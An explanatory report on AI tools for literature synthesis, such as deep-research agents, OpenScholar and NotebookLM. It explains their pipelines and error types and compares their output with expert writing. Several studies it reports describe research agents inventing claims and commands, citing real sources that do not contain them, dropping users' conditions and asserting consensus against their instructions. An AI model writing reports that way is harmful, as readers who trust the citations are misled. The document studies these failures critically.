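# AI tools for literature synthesis and research explanation: how accurate they are and whether they keep people informed

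## What are AI literature tools, and what does it take to be informed by them?

AI literature tools are programs that use language models to find, summarise or explain research. Scientists use them to learn what others have published on a question, and officials, journalists and students use them for subjects they have no training in. They all hope to learn what a body of research contains without reading most of it. Most published tests cover models released between 2024 and early 2026, and newer models may do better or worse, so an error rate is of little use unless the model is named.

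### Three kinds of tool

Review automation handles parts of literature reviews that researchers have long done by hand. The most demanding kind is the systematic review, which follows a written protocol to search for every study on a question and records what it excluded. Reviewers search databases, screen titles and abstracts (often thousands) for relevance, extract results from the remaining studies, and combine them. Elicit, a commercial product, does much of this work. It searches a large index of papers, screens the papers it finds against the user's criteria, and fills a table with details from each one, such as the sample size or outcome.

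A deep-research agent is a language-model system that takes a question, searches the web and writes a long report with citations. The process takes some minutes because the agent searches, processes the results and searches again before writing. OpenAI and Google sell such agents, and DR Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is an open one. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes DR Tulu as an extension of the institute's earlier work on answering scientific questions, with multi-step search added to allow longer, more comprehensive reports.

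An explainer is a text or audio piece that restates a paper or research area for people who have not read it. With Google's NotebookLM, a user can upload a paper and get a summary, answers to questions, or a podcast-style conversation between two synthetic voices. The user has usually chosen the document, so poor search is less of a concern than with the other tools. The main concerns are whether the explainer is faithful to the paper and whether the reader or listener understands the paper afterward.

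These categories overlap. For example, the report generator in Ai2's research assistant, Asta, falls somewhere between a review tool and an agent. Review tools and agents both aim to produce a literature synthesis, which combines the findings of many papers into one account of what is known on a question.

### How the tools write and search

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, which enables it to reproduce grammar, style and many facts but does not give it a catalogue of the works in that text. Because references have a regular form (surnames, year, title, journal), a model can produce one that is plausible in every part for a paper that does not exist.

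The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents fetched for the question instead of from memory alone. A search program first looks for passages relevant to the question. The software gives these to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Ai2 and the University of Washington built OpenScholar this way. The researchers assembled 45 million open-access papers, indexed short snippets of their full text, and paired the index with a model they had trained for scientific synthesis. One advantage is that the system can use papers that appeared after the model was trained.

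Ai2 justified the effort by saying that general-purpose systems, when asked for evidence, "often cite irrelevant work or invent sources outright". Ai2 was describing competitors while announcing its own product, and it gave no rate. The mechanism itself does leave room for error, because the search can miss relevant passages or return the wrong ones, and nothing forces the model to keep to what the passages contain.

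Recall and precision measure how well a search has gone. Recall, which medical researchers also call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant studies that a search or screening finds. Precision is the share of the studies found that are relevant. If 40 relevant studies exist and a tool returns 50 papers, 30 of them relevant, its recall is 30/40, or 75%, and its precision is 30/50, or 60%. Raising one measure tends to lower the other. A tool that returned all 5,000 papers in a database containing the 40 relevant studies would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 0.8%.

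A user can notice poor precision because the 20 irrelevant papers appear in the results, but can't notice poor recall that way because the ten missing studies don't appear. Measuring recall requires a list of the relevant studies from another source. The missing studies can also skew the evidence. If 24 of the 40 relevant studies found that a treatment works and 16 found no effect, 60% of the evidence is favourable. If the ten missed studies are all among the 16, the user sees 30 real studies, of which 24, or 80%, are favourable.

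### Why people want them

The most obvious reason is volume. Computer science researchers post most of their work on arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers that have not yet gone through peer review. They posted 136,823 new computer science papers there in 2025, nearly twice the 70,084 posted in 2022 (arXiv, *Article statistics for 2025* and *Article statistics for 2022*). The artificial intelligence section has grown faster. Its monthly listing had 169 entries in October 2016, 1,704 in October 2022 and 4,912 in October 2025, a 29-fold rise in nine years (*Authors and titles for cs.AI in Oct 2016*, *Authors and titles for cs.AI in Oct 2022* and *Authors and titles for October 2025*).

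The figures for 2026 are of similar size. The running list for the year, *Authors and titles for 2026*, had 19,667 entries by 10 May, or about 150 a day, and *Authors and titles for July 2026* has 4,580. That is fewer than in October 2025, but July was also slower than October in 2025, at least for computer science as a whole. Reading only the abstracts on the July list, at two minutes each, would take about 153 hours, or nearly a month of full-time work.

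These counts are only rough measures of AI research. arXiv's category guide, *Computer Science*, lists machine learning, robotics, computer vision, language processing and multiagent systems in separate sections, so the artificial intelligence section leaves out much of what most people would call AI research. The computer science total, however, includes much that has nothing to do with AI. *Real Deep Research for AI, Robotics and Beyond* (Zou, Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts AI and robotics at over 10,000 papers a year, far below any of the preprint counts, presumably because it counts something narrower. It also concludes that researchers find it increasingly difficult to stay up to date, and proposes an automated pipeline for surveying a field as the solution.

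The growth extends beyond computer science. AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025, according to the United Nations University (UNU) summary of Stanford's AI Index for 2026. arXiv receives roughly 24,000 submissions a month across all its fields, according to Physics Today. It passed three million articles in 2026, four years after its founder, Paul Ginsparg, predicted that this would take four and a half years, according to an arXiv blog post excerpted by the Open Access Tracking Project (2026).

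Some of this growth comes from language models. The Decoder, a news site, reported that arXiv had tightened its moderation of review articles and position papers in computer science after a surge of AI-generated reviews, and that it would rely on outside peer review to filter them. A tool that condenses a hundred papers into one saves its user reading, but if the user posts the result, everyone else has one more paper to read.

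Volume is only part of the difficulty, and *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) argues that it is not the main part. The paper compares research to climbing a mountain where everyone who reaches the top adds more stones. It argues that people take the hard climb for granted, although much of the difficulty exists because earlier researchers published results without explaining them well, and often without having digested the ideas themselves. Olah and Carter called this backlog of undone work research debt and defined it as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Interpretive labour is the effort of explaining or understanding an idea.

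They reason that in a group of N people who all want to follow each other's work, each person has to explain their own work once and understand the work of N − 1 others. If explaining takes a hours and understanding one colleague takes b hours, each person spends a + b(N − 1) hours. For 100 researchers with one paper each, ten hours per write-up and three hours to understand each colleague's paper come to 10 + 3 × 99 = 307 hours per person. If another twenty hours on each write-up cut the reading time to one hour, the total would fall to 30 + 99 = 129. Good explanations save more time in bigger fields. Without them, people cope by specialising, and the field fragments.

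The essay has stayed relevant in machine learning. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) addresses the same problem and proposes new interfaces and technologies to close the gap in comprehension. The entry on distillation at the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, quotes the essay at length (ed. Raemon, 2020).

An automatic explainer could lower b for every reader with almost no effort from the author. But Olah and Carter also held that a field cannot hand the work of distillation to less skilled non-experts, because a good explanation often transforms the idea and takes as much understanding as the discovery did. They were writing about people, but if the point also applies to software, an explainer can smooth the prose of a badly digested idea without improving the idea itself. Mistakes may also be harder to catch than in the tutorials and textbooks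 they had in mind. Thousands of people read the same textbook and some of them report its mistakes, but a tool may write a new explanation for each user, and only that user is in a position to notice its mistakes.

### Four conditions for being informed

A person who relies on one of these tools is informed about a subject if the tool's claims are true, the output covers the important work, the person understands it, and the person knows how far to trust it. Each of these four conditions can fail while the other three hold, as an invented case shows.

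Suppose an adviser in an education ministry asks an AI literature tool for a one-page briefing on whether schools could use watermarks to catch machine-written essays. Watermarks are statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output so that a detector can recognise it later. In this example, there are twelve studies. In nine, students edited the text lightly, and the detector still caught 95% of the watermarked essays while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In the other three, a second model rewrote the whole text, and the detector caught only 30% of the watermarked essays.

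Suppose first that the briefing lists all twelve studies and explains them clearly, but wrongly gives the detection rate after rewriting as 80%. The adviser sensibly treats the number as provisional, as she would any unchecked figure, but she still doesn't have the right one.

The briefing might instead cover only the nine studies of light editing, report them correctly, and note the date its search stopped. The adviser would understand all of it and know that newer work may exist. But she wouldn't learn the finding that matters most to a school, which is that a student can defeat the detector by running the essay through another model.

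In another version, the briefing is correct and complete, but the adviser misreads it and comes away with a false belief. She takes "catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%" to mean that an essay the detector flags is almost certainly machine-written. But if 100 of 10,000 lightly edited essays carry a watermark, the detector catches 95 of them and also flags 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about half of the accused students did nothing wrong.

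Finally, the briefing may be correct and complete, and the adviser may understand every line but not know how often the tool is wrong. She might accept the briefing because it reads well, which does no harm this time but could lead her to accept a wrong one later. Or she might reject it because software wrote it, and lose a correct answer. Polished writing is no longer a reliable sign of good work. Data & Society, a research institute, describes arXiv moderators who now face papers that are well written and full of citations but have no substance.

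A reader has a false sense of being current when they believe they are up to date but their picture of the field is wrong, incomplete or not understood. This is the worst position for a reader because they fail one of the first three conditions without suspecting it, while someone who has read nothing at least knows they haven't.

### Four errors

Researchers who test the tools mostly count errors in the output, and four kinds come up again and again.

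A fabricated citation is a reference or web address for a work that does not exist. It is the easiest of the four to establish, since a checker only has to look for the work, and institutions have begun to punish it. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported in May that arXiv would ban scientists for a year if their papers contained hallucinated references or other obvious traces of AI generation. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", which includes citations to non-existent papers. Misspelling an author's name or giving the wrong year for a real paper is a lesser fault, but some counts do not separate such errors from fabricated citations.

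An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not contain what the report attributes to it. The link works and the title looks right, so readers can find the error only by opening the source and reading the relevant part. In the adviser's briefing, an example would be the 80% figure with a correct reference to one of the three rewriting studies.

An omission is missing information that a reader needs to judge the question. The tool may miss a whole study, which is what recall measures, or it may find the study but leave out a qualification, such as that all the participants came from one school. A checker needs a separate search to find a missing study, because reading the report line by line cannot reveal it.

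An overstatement is a claim that is stronger or broader than the evidence behind it. For example, a summary might present a result in mice as a result about patients, change "was associated with" to "caused", or extend a finding about one language model to language models in general. An overstatement can also be counted as an unsupported citation, depending on the grader. A strict grader may decide that a source does not support an exaggerated version of its own finding, while a lenient one accepts the citation because the source is right and the claim is roughly right. Two tests of the same tool can therefore produce quite different error rates even if neither contains a mistake.

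## How does a research agent turn a question into a cited report?

A deep-research agent produces its report in stages, and each stage passes text to the next. A mistake at any stage can reach the report, where the reader can't tell which stage it came from. *LiveResearchBench* (2025) compares 17 systems and separates those in which one model does everything from those that divide the work among several agents. Each of these agents is a language model with its own instructions and only part of the material. Both designs go through roughly the same stages.

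### From plan to finished report

The model first plans the report by splitting the question into smaller ones and drafting an outline. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems that plan differently: AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator (the agent that directs the others and assembles the final report) writes the plan before any search. AI-Q has a separate planner that works from search results. A plan written before any search can contain only the sub-questions that the model can come up with from its training. If the education adviser's agent planned a section on how accurate watermark detectors are but none on how students evade them, it might never look for the three studies of rewriting.

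The agent next gathers sources, a stage that *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces to three commands: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a list of titles, web addresses and short snippets, while a fetch returns the text of one page. The software adds each result to a running history, which the model uses to produce its next command. The process ends when the model produces "stop".

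Many of these commands fail. Yu and colleagues followed MiroThinker-30B, an open model, through 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. The model took about 47 steps per task, and a quarter of the steps went wrong. In 434 of the 4,666 steps it used a tool for the wrong job, such as by typing a web address into the search box, and in 392 the website blocked it. The model can often recover by trying something else. On GAIA, another test, 72% of its steps contained a fault, but it still answered 63% of the questions correctly.

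Stopping too soon does more damage. GPT-5, used as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), found that GPT-5 mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 75 of 100 tasks on XBench-DS, a Chinese-language search test. On BrowseComp, GPT-5 mini relied on the snippets without opening the pages in 20 of 100 tasks. MiroThinker rarely stopped too soon, but poor search queries were its main problem in 47 of the 100 BrowseComp tasks.

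The system must then condense what it has fetched. MS-Agent's search tool sends up to 50,000 characters of a page to a small model, which returns a summary and key excerpts. Any text beyond that limit is lost, which in a long paper could include the limitations section. A researcher agent turns the summaries and excerpts into notes, which usually combine several sources and include a marker for each.

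Finally, the orchestrator assembles the report, mainly from the notes, so it may never process the full text of a paper it cites. It copies the citation markers from the notes, and the software converts them into links. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator also revises the draft, and each revision can remove a sentence's citation or attach the wrong one.

### OpenScholar's shorter route

Ai2's OpenScholar searches a fixed library of 45 million papers and has no separate note-taking agents. To build the library, Asai, He and colleagues (2024, *OpenScholar*) split each paper's text into 250-word blocks and put the paper's title at the head of each, which produced 234 million passages. The newest papers dated from October 2024, but the researchers ran their tests on an older collection that ended in January 2023.

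OpenScholar finds passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small model computes an embedding for every passage in advance. When someone asks a question, the model computes an embedding for it too, and the software picks the 100 passages with the closest numbers. A question about cheating can therefore bring up a passage about "machine-written coursework" even if the two share no words.

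Two other searches add to this pool. For the first, the language model turns the question into keywords. The software looks up each one in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and takes the abstracts of the ten most-cited papers. Ranking by citations is a drawback for someone who wants to know what is new, because it favours older papers, which have had more time to be cited. The second is a web search limited to academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed. It adds ten more results, with the full text if the paper is open access.

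The pool now holds at least a hundred passages and sometimes a thousand. Many are only loosely relevant, because the embedding model processed the question and the passages separately. A second model, the reranker, processes the question and each passage together and scores how well they match. This is practical for a few hundred passages but would be far too slow for 234 million. Asai and colleagues trained the reranker on relevance scores from Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The software also gives some weight to citation counts and allows no more than three passages per paper, so one long paper can't fill the list.

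The language model then writes a draft from the top passages, with a citation marker for each passage it uses. Next it writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that the answer covers only one kind of experiment. If a comment identifies missing content, the model writes a new search query, and the software retrieves more passages. The model revises the draft for one comment at a time. Revision doesn't always help. When Asai and colleagues used this process to generate training data, the model they used as a judge rated the first draft above the final one about 20% of the time, because the final draft was over-edited or repetitive.

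In the last step, the model looks for scientific claims that lack a proper citation and adds one from the retrieved passages. This safeguard is limited because the model is checking its own claims and searching for sources to fit sentences it has already written. It may cite a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim.

OpenScholar's writer works directly from the source passages, which is an advantage over the multi-agent systems because there are no intermediate notes where errors could creep in. Each citation marker refers to a retrieved passage, so there is little room for a fabricated citation. In the preprint's own tests, experts preferred answers from OpenScholar's small version to expert-written ones about half the time. Ai2 later opened the passage index to other developers through Semantic Scholar.

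An open-web agent covers more sources than OpenScholar. It can find grey literature, which is research published outside journals and conferences, such as a laboratory's blog post or a forum discussion. OpenScholar's library consists of papers, and its web search stays on academic sites. This matters little for a field that publishes mostly in journals, but the library may contain nothing about last week's model release.

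### One claim on its way to the report

Suppose the adviser's agent is a multi-agent system and finds a paper reporting that the detector caught 30% of watermarked essays after a second model had rewritten them. If all goes well, the searcher, which condenses the search results, extracts the sentence with that result. The researcher then writes "Rewriting cuts detection to 30%" and cites the paper, and the orchestrator puts the same claim and citation in the report.

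The searcher might instead summarise this paper together with one on light editing and write that detectors catch 95% of essays "even after rewriting". This error can reach the adviser even if no later agent makes a mistake. The researcher copies the false figure with links to both papers, the orchestrator copies both the figure and the links, and the report cites two real papers for a claim that neither contains.

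The researcher can also introduce errors. It might add from the model's memory that the essays came from secondary schools, which neither paper mentions. Or it might report the correct 30% but cite only the paper on light editing, so the citation wouldn't support the claim.

At the last stage, the orchestrator might drop the link while shortening a paragraph. It might also present a sentence from the planner's outline, which has no sources, as a finding. Or it might overstate the result by writing that "watermark detection is unreliable", when the detector did well on lightly edited essays.

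Hirsch and colleagues sort such failures into four types by comparing each sentence with the material the agent received. A hallucination is a sentence that the material does not fully support. Uncited input reliance occurs when the material supports a sentence only with the help of passages that had no citation themselves. An uncited output is a sentence that has no citation but should have carried one over from the material. A sentence with insufficient citations has some of the citations it needs, but not all.

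They found real cases much like the invented one. In one AI-Q run, a search service's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim with links, and the final report cited three real articles for it.

In another run, the researcher made up a procedure for scheduling Google's cloud software, including the commands, and cited Google's official documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague sentence about "scheduled bounds" and kept the link. An engineer would have found that the commands were fake by trying them, but a reader can test much less in the vaguer sentence.

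### Where the mistakes begin

Hirsch and colleagues measured how often each of the three agents goes wrong on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a standard test for research agents. In May 2026, the agents held the top three places among open-source entries on its leaderboard. The researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent per task, or roughly 200 in total for most agents, and used GPT-5 mini to judge them.

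The systems run on different models. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 for its planner and orchestrator, the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B for its researcher, and Tavily, a commercial search service, as its searcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 for the orchestrator, GPT-5 mini for the researcher and a reporter that drafts the chapters, and GPT-5 nano for the searcher. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything. The table gives the percentage of sampled outputs that contained a mistake.

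| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher: summary of one document | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher: summary of several documents | 62.0% | none | none |
| Planner's outline | 22.0% | none | none |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

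The systems were mostly accurate when they handled one document at a time and much less accurate when they combined several. AI-Q offers the clearest comparison because its searcher does both. Mistakes appeared in 3.8% of its single-document snippets and in 62.0% of the sentences in its summaries of several documents. Rewriting could explain some of that gap, since the snippets are copied text and the summaries are new text. But MS-Agent's summaries of single documents are also new text, and their mistake rate was only 0.9%. Combining sources therefore seems to cause more mistakes than rewriting does.

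Using only the finished reports, the researchers then measured the citation support rate, which is the share of claims backed by the sources cited for them. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They also traced each unsupported sentence back through the agents to find where the error began. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher agent.

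Of about 236 errors in the final reports, 200 (84.7%) began at the orchestrator, even though AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences and the orchestrator in only 30.9%. The researcher's rate covers everything it wrote, including material that the orchestrator never used.

The tracing method also attributes too many errors to the orchestrator, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent whose sentence fails the test. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method counts the missing citation as the orchestrator's error and never checks the researcher's note. So the 84.7% does not mean that the notes were mostly harmless. Hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's mistakes, so about 56% of its sentences contained something its sources did not fully support.

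The type of error matters to a reader as much as the number of errors. About 70% of the errors that began at AI-Q's orchestrator were citation faults, such as a missing link, and in those cases the claim may well be true. Hallucinations made up about 31% of all the errors in AI-Q's reports. MS-Agent's low score is partly a formatting problem, because its reports sometimes cite internal notes by code numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

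TrajectoryKit is the most worrying case. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its reports, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit still scored about as well as MS-Agent on a standard measure of report quality. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the weaker model is responsible, not the way the system divides the work, but they did not test this by running the same system with different models.

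All these figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Graduate students checked it by classifying 50 sentences from AI-Q, with two people labelling each sentence and a third settling disagreements. The judge agreed with their labels on 76% of the sentences, though with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%. The gap between 3.8% and 62.0% is far too wide for the judge's errors to explain easily, but small differences between agents may not be real. The students checked only sentences from AI-Q, so there is less evidence that the judge is accurate for the other two systems.

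### Two simple repairs

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. In one, they gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

The citation support rate rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and to 69.6% with the instruction. (The starting rate differs from the earlier 58.7% because this test used more tasks.) The share of citations that supported their sentence also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction. Report quality hardly changed.

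The standard errors on the support rates were three to four points, so chance could account for some of the gain. The evidence that the instruction changed what the orchestrator did is stronger. Sentences with a missing citation fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%. The researcher's share of the errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as expected when the orchestrator makes fewer. After either repair, about three in ten claims still lacked support from their cited sources.

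### Conflicting sources and forgotten instructions

A report can pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still mislead, for instance by citing one study correctly and ignoring another that contradicts it. Yu and colleagues looked for such failures in two research systems, Open Deep Research (running on GPT-5) and Step Deep Research (running on Step-3.5-Flash), using 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench.

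They counted three types of failure, and a single run could have more than one. In contradiction neglect, the agent doesn't reconcile sources that disagree, and often relies on whichever it found early. This happened in 10 of the Open Deep Research runs and 23 of the Step Deep Research runs. For example, in a task about whether a small airport measurably affects its region, the agent gave conflicting figures for the Rapid City airport without reconciling them.

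Synthesis hallucination means filling a gap in the evidence with unsupported material, often because the requested format has a space for it. The counts of synthesis hallucination were 25 for Open Deep Research and 80 for Step Deep Research. Goal drifting means losing track of the user's instructions as the history grows. It was the main weakness of Open Deep Research, affecting 51 runs compared with 7 for Step Deep Research. For example, an adviser who asked about watermarking in schools might get a competent report on watermarking in general.

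Open Deep Research had none of these failures in 44 runs, and Step Deep Research in 13. This doesn't show which design is better, because the two systems also run on different models. GPT-5 was both the model inside Open Deep Research and the judge, so it may have been lenient towards its own output.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar check to the commercial research agents of Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and to an open one from Salesforce. The companies don't publish full logs, so the researchers reconstructed each run from the steps and links displayed on screen. They could not score Grok's planning because the interface doesn't show it.

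The researchers chose the 100 questions to cause errors. Two other agents had done worst on 75 of them, and the researchers altered the other 25 so that no answer existed. An ordinary user should therefore expect lower error rates than the study found. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything the agents had retrieved. For another 7% to 21%, the cited document did not support the claim but a different retrieved document did. These percentages include claims the agents made while working as well as those in the final report.

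OpenAI's agent also neglected 4% of the user's conditions, Gemini's 19% and Salesforce's 28%. Gemini's agent identified none of the 25 unanswerable questions as unanswerable. Salesforce's identified 80% of them, but it answered none of the 25 answerable questions correctly.

Zhan and colleagues followed whole runs, so they could also see when errors began. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors came in the first third of the run. Hirsch and colleagues found that most of AI-Q's errors began at the orchestrator, which works last. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Zhan and colleagues looked for the earliest error in a chain, while Hirsch and colleagues stopped at the latest one, and they tested different systems. The same sentence in a report can be affected by a false claim made early in the run and a citation left out near the end.

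The agents drew heavily on their early search results and much less on later ones, even when the later ones were more relevant. The first few sources may therefore have shaped most of a report, though a user who sees an agent go through 60 may reasonably assume that all of them contributed.

The agents also favoured points that many sources repeated. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by content and compared large and small groups that were about equally relevant to the question. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, and each of the six ignored a larger share of the small groups. In the adviser's case, the nine studies of light editing would form a large group and the three studies of rewriting a small one. An agent could retrieve all twelve and still leave out the rewriting studies, whose finding matters most to a school.

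## How do AI syntheses compare with what experts write?

Human experts also miss and misread studies, so an AI report is easier to judge beside a person's attempt at the same question. The comparison most favourable to the tools, published in Nature in February 2026, evaluated OpenScholar, Ai2's system for answering scientific questions. According to Nature's press release, OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than expert-written ones around 50% to 70% of the time. In other tests, experts have preferred the human text, once by a wide margin.

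### OpenScholar's correctness score

Asai and colleagues tested the system on ScholarQABench, which includes 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience that each take several papers to answer. The researchers could score only the citations on 2,759 of these, because those questions have no reference answers. Of the remaining multi-paper questions, they used 100 in computer science to measure correctness and another 108 to compare the system with human writers.

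Specialists listed an average of 4.4 key ingredients of a good answer for each of the 100 questions. An OpenAI model then marked the answers out of 100, with 60% of the marks for the ingredients and 40% for general qualities such as length, expertise and citations. OpenScholar's small version scored 51.1, which was 6.1 points above GPT-4o (45.0) and 5.5 points above PaperQA2 (45.6), a literature agent that runs on GPT-4o. The press release gives these gaps as percentages instead of points.

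A score of 51.1 mostly measures whether an answer contains what the specialists expected, not what percentage of its statements are true, and a long answer has more chances to contain what they expected. The specialists saw answers from four AI services, including GPT-4o, before they settled their lists of what an answer should contain. They often asked for background material, which language models supply easily. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour a model over a system that answers the question directly.

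GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it had to answer from memory, and most of the references it gave did not exist. When the researchers gave it passages from OpenScholar's library, its score rose from 45.0 to 52.4, slightly above that of the small OpenScholar. With OpenScholar's full process of reranking and revision, GPT-4o reached 57.7, so access to the papers accounted for more of the gain than the rest of the process. The test used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was already old when the Nature paper came out, so OpenScholar's lead over it is weak evidence about current commercial tools.

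### What the graders preferred

Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers answered the 108 questions without AI tools, taking an average of 56 minutes per question. Sixteen experts, including those 12, then compared the human and AI answers blind, and nobody graded answers to their own questions. The experts preferred the answer from the small version of OpenScholar in 50.8% of comparisons and the human answer in 36.9%, and called the rest ties. When OpenScholar ran on GPT-4o, they preferred its answer in 70.0% of comparisons and the human answer in 23.2%. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o alone in only 31.9%.

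The small OpenScholar's answers were twice as long as the human answers, and the GPT-4o version's were 2.4 times as long. To find out whether length explained the result, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten the GPT-4o version's answers to 50 of the questions to about 333 words each, close to human length. Experts preferred the shortened answer or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full-length answers, so length alone probably doesn't explain why the GPT-4o version won. The researchers did not repeat the test on the small version, which had a much narrower lead.

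Coverage explains more of the graders' choices. On a five-point scale, they put the small OpenScholar model 0.7 points above the human writers for coverage, but 0.3 below them for organisation and 0.4 below for relevance. Coverage was also the most common key reason in the 59 written explanations that the researchers analysed, appearing in 29% of them. In an hour, a person can read only a few papers, while OpenScholar can draw on passages from many. Some graders still complained that it had chosen outdated or less representative papers.

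The test is much weaker evidence of whether the answers were true. The graders scored organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, and spent about five minutes on each comparison, which left little time to open the cited papers. A wrong figure would lose marks only if the grader already knew the right one. The AI answers were also compared with what a young researcher could write in an hour, which is a fair benchmark for a quick answer but not for a published review.

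### Experts who preferred the human text

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten specialists ranked summaries by an expert and by three models with access to sources (Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1). The expert's summaries scored highest on every measure. The specialists valued the clinical experience behind a summary and details that general scales leave out, such as the dose of a medication. However, they correctly identified a summary's source in only 32 of 50 attempts.

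A much larger test supports the same conclusion. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, took topics from highly cited surveys of AI research and recruited 105 people who had written AI papers as judges. Each judge saw two anonymous drafts on a topic they knew and chose the better one on five criteria, including which would make the better starting point for a researcher. The judges made about 3,000 comparisons. In the 904 matches between AI and human drafts that had a clear winner, the AI systems won 208 (23.0%).

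The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a wider gap means a more one-sided match. Human drafts scored 1,669 for overall usefulness, and GPT-5.2, the best AI system, scored 1,449. On the usual Elo scale, that gap gives GPT-5.2 about a 22% chance of beating a human draft. Its chance was about 26% on structure, meaning how well a draft sorts earlier work into categories and comparisons, and about 46% on supporting claims with relevant citations, where the gap was only 29 points.

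GPT-5.2 was therefore nearly as good as the human writers at attaching evidence to claims, but much worse at deciding how the research in a field fits together. Lack of access to papers is unlikely to be the reason, since AI researchers post most of their papers online for free. OpenScholar may have done so much better against people because its task was smaller. Its questions called for answers of a few hundred words, where covering more papers is a clear advantage. A survey needs an argument about which papers belong together, and extra papers make that harder.

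AI systems also seem to do better when they only have to judge one document. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI-written reviews of journal articles beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct.

### Newer models on a known set of papers

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-5.2 on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a published review of 102 articles that mention it. The researchers gave the same articles to Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and NotebookLM (running Gemini 3.5), and each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Because the tools did not have to find the articles themselves, poor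 search could not affect the results.

Schultz and a second storm researcher, who had not worked on the published review, scored the three texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which. They did not score a human synthesis for comparison, so the test cannot show how often the tools would beat people. Both rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. The second researcher gave scores of 3.6 to 3.8 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight, and called one text "just a summary without any insights".

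Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the tools reported the literature without synthesising it. The scores support this less firmly than the comments do, because Schultz, one of the two graders, gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight. He also gave it a clear lead overall, averaging 4.3 against 3.7 for NotebookLM and 3.3 for Codex, while his colleague's averages for the three were all 2.8 or 2.9. Because the two graders disagreed this much, the ranking is weak evidence of which tool is best. The instructions penalised unsupported statements and offered no reward for a justified interpretation, which may also have held the tools back.

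One fault the graders agreed on was that all three tools expressed more confidence than the articles justified when describing where the literature agrees, although the instructions told them not to claim a consensus without evidence. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". Mistaking passing mentions for findings may help explain this, because it makes agreement look greater than it is. In another exercise in the same study, the tools had to separate the 18 articles that discuss the plume in substance from the 84 that mention it in passing. They recognised all 18, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial.

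One of the errors shows why such grading needs people who know the subject. A synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but the original 1968 definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles also describe the plume as warm and moist, so a citation check would not have caught the error.

### Scoring by rubric

Experts with this knowledge are scarce and expensive, so most tests of deep-research agents use rubrics and LLM judges. A rubric lists what a good report on a particular question should contain or avoid, with points for each criterion. For the adviser's question about watermarks, one criterion might award 20 points for stating that detection fell to 30% after rewriting, and another might deduct 25 for claiming that students cannot remove a watermark. The judge decides whether the report meets each criterion. A report that earns 80 of 100 available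 points but loses 25 for the false claim scores 55%.

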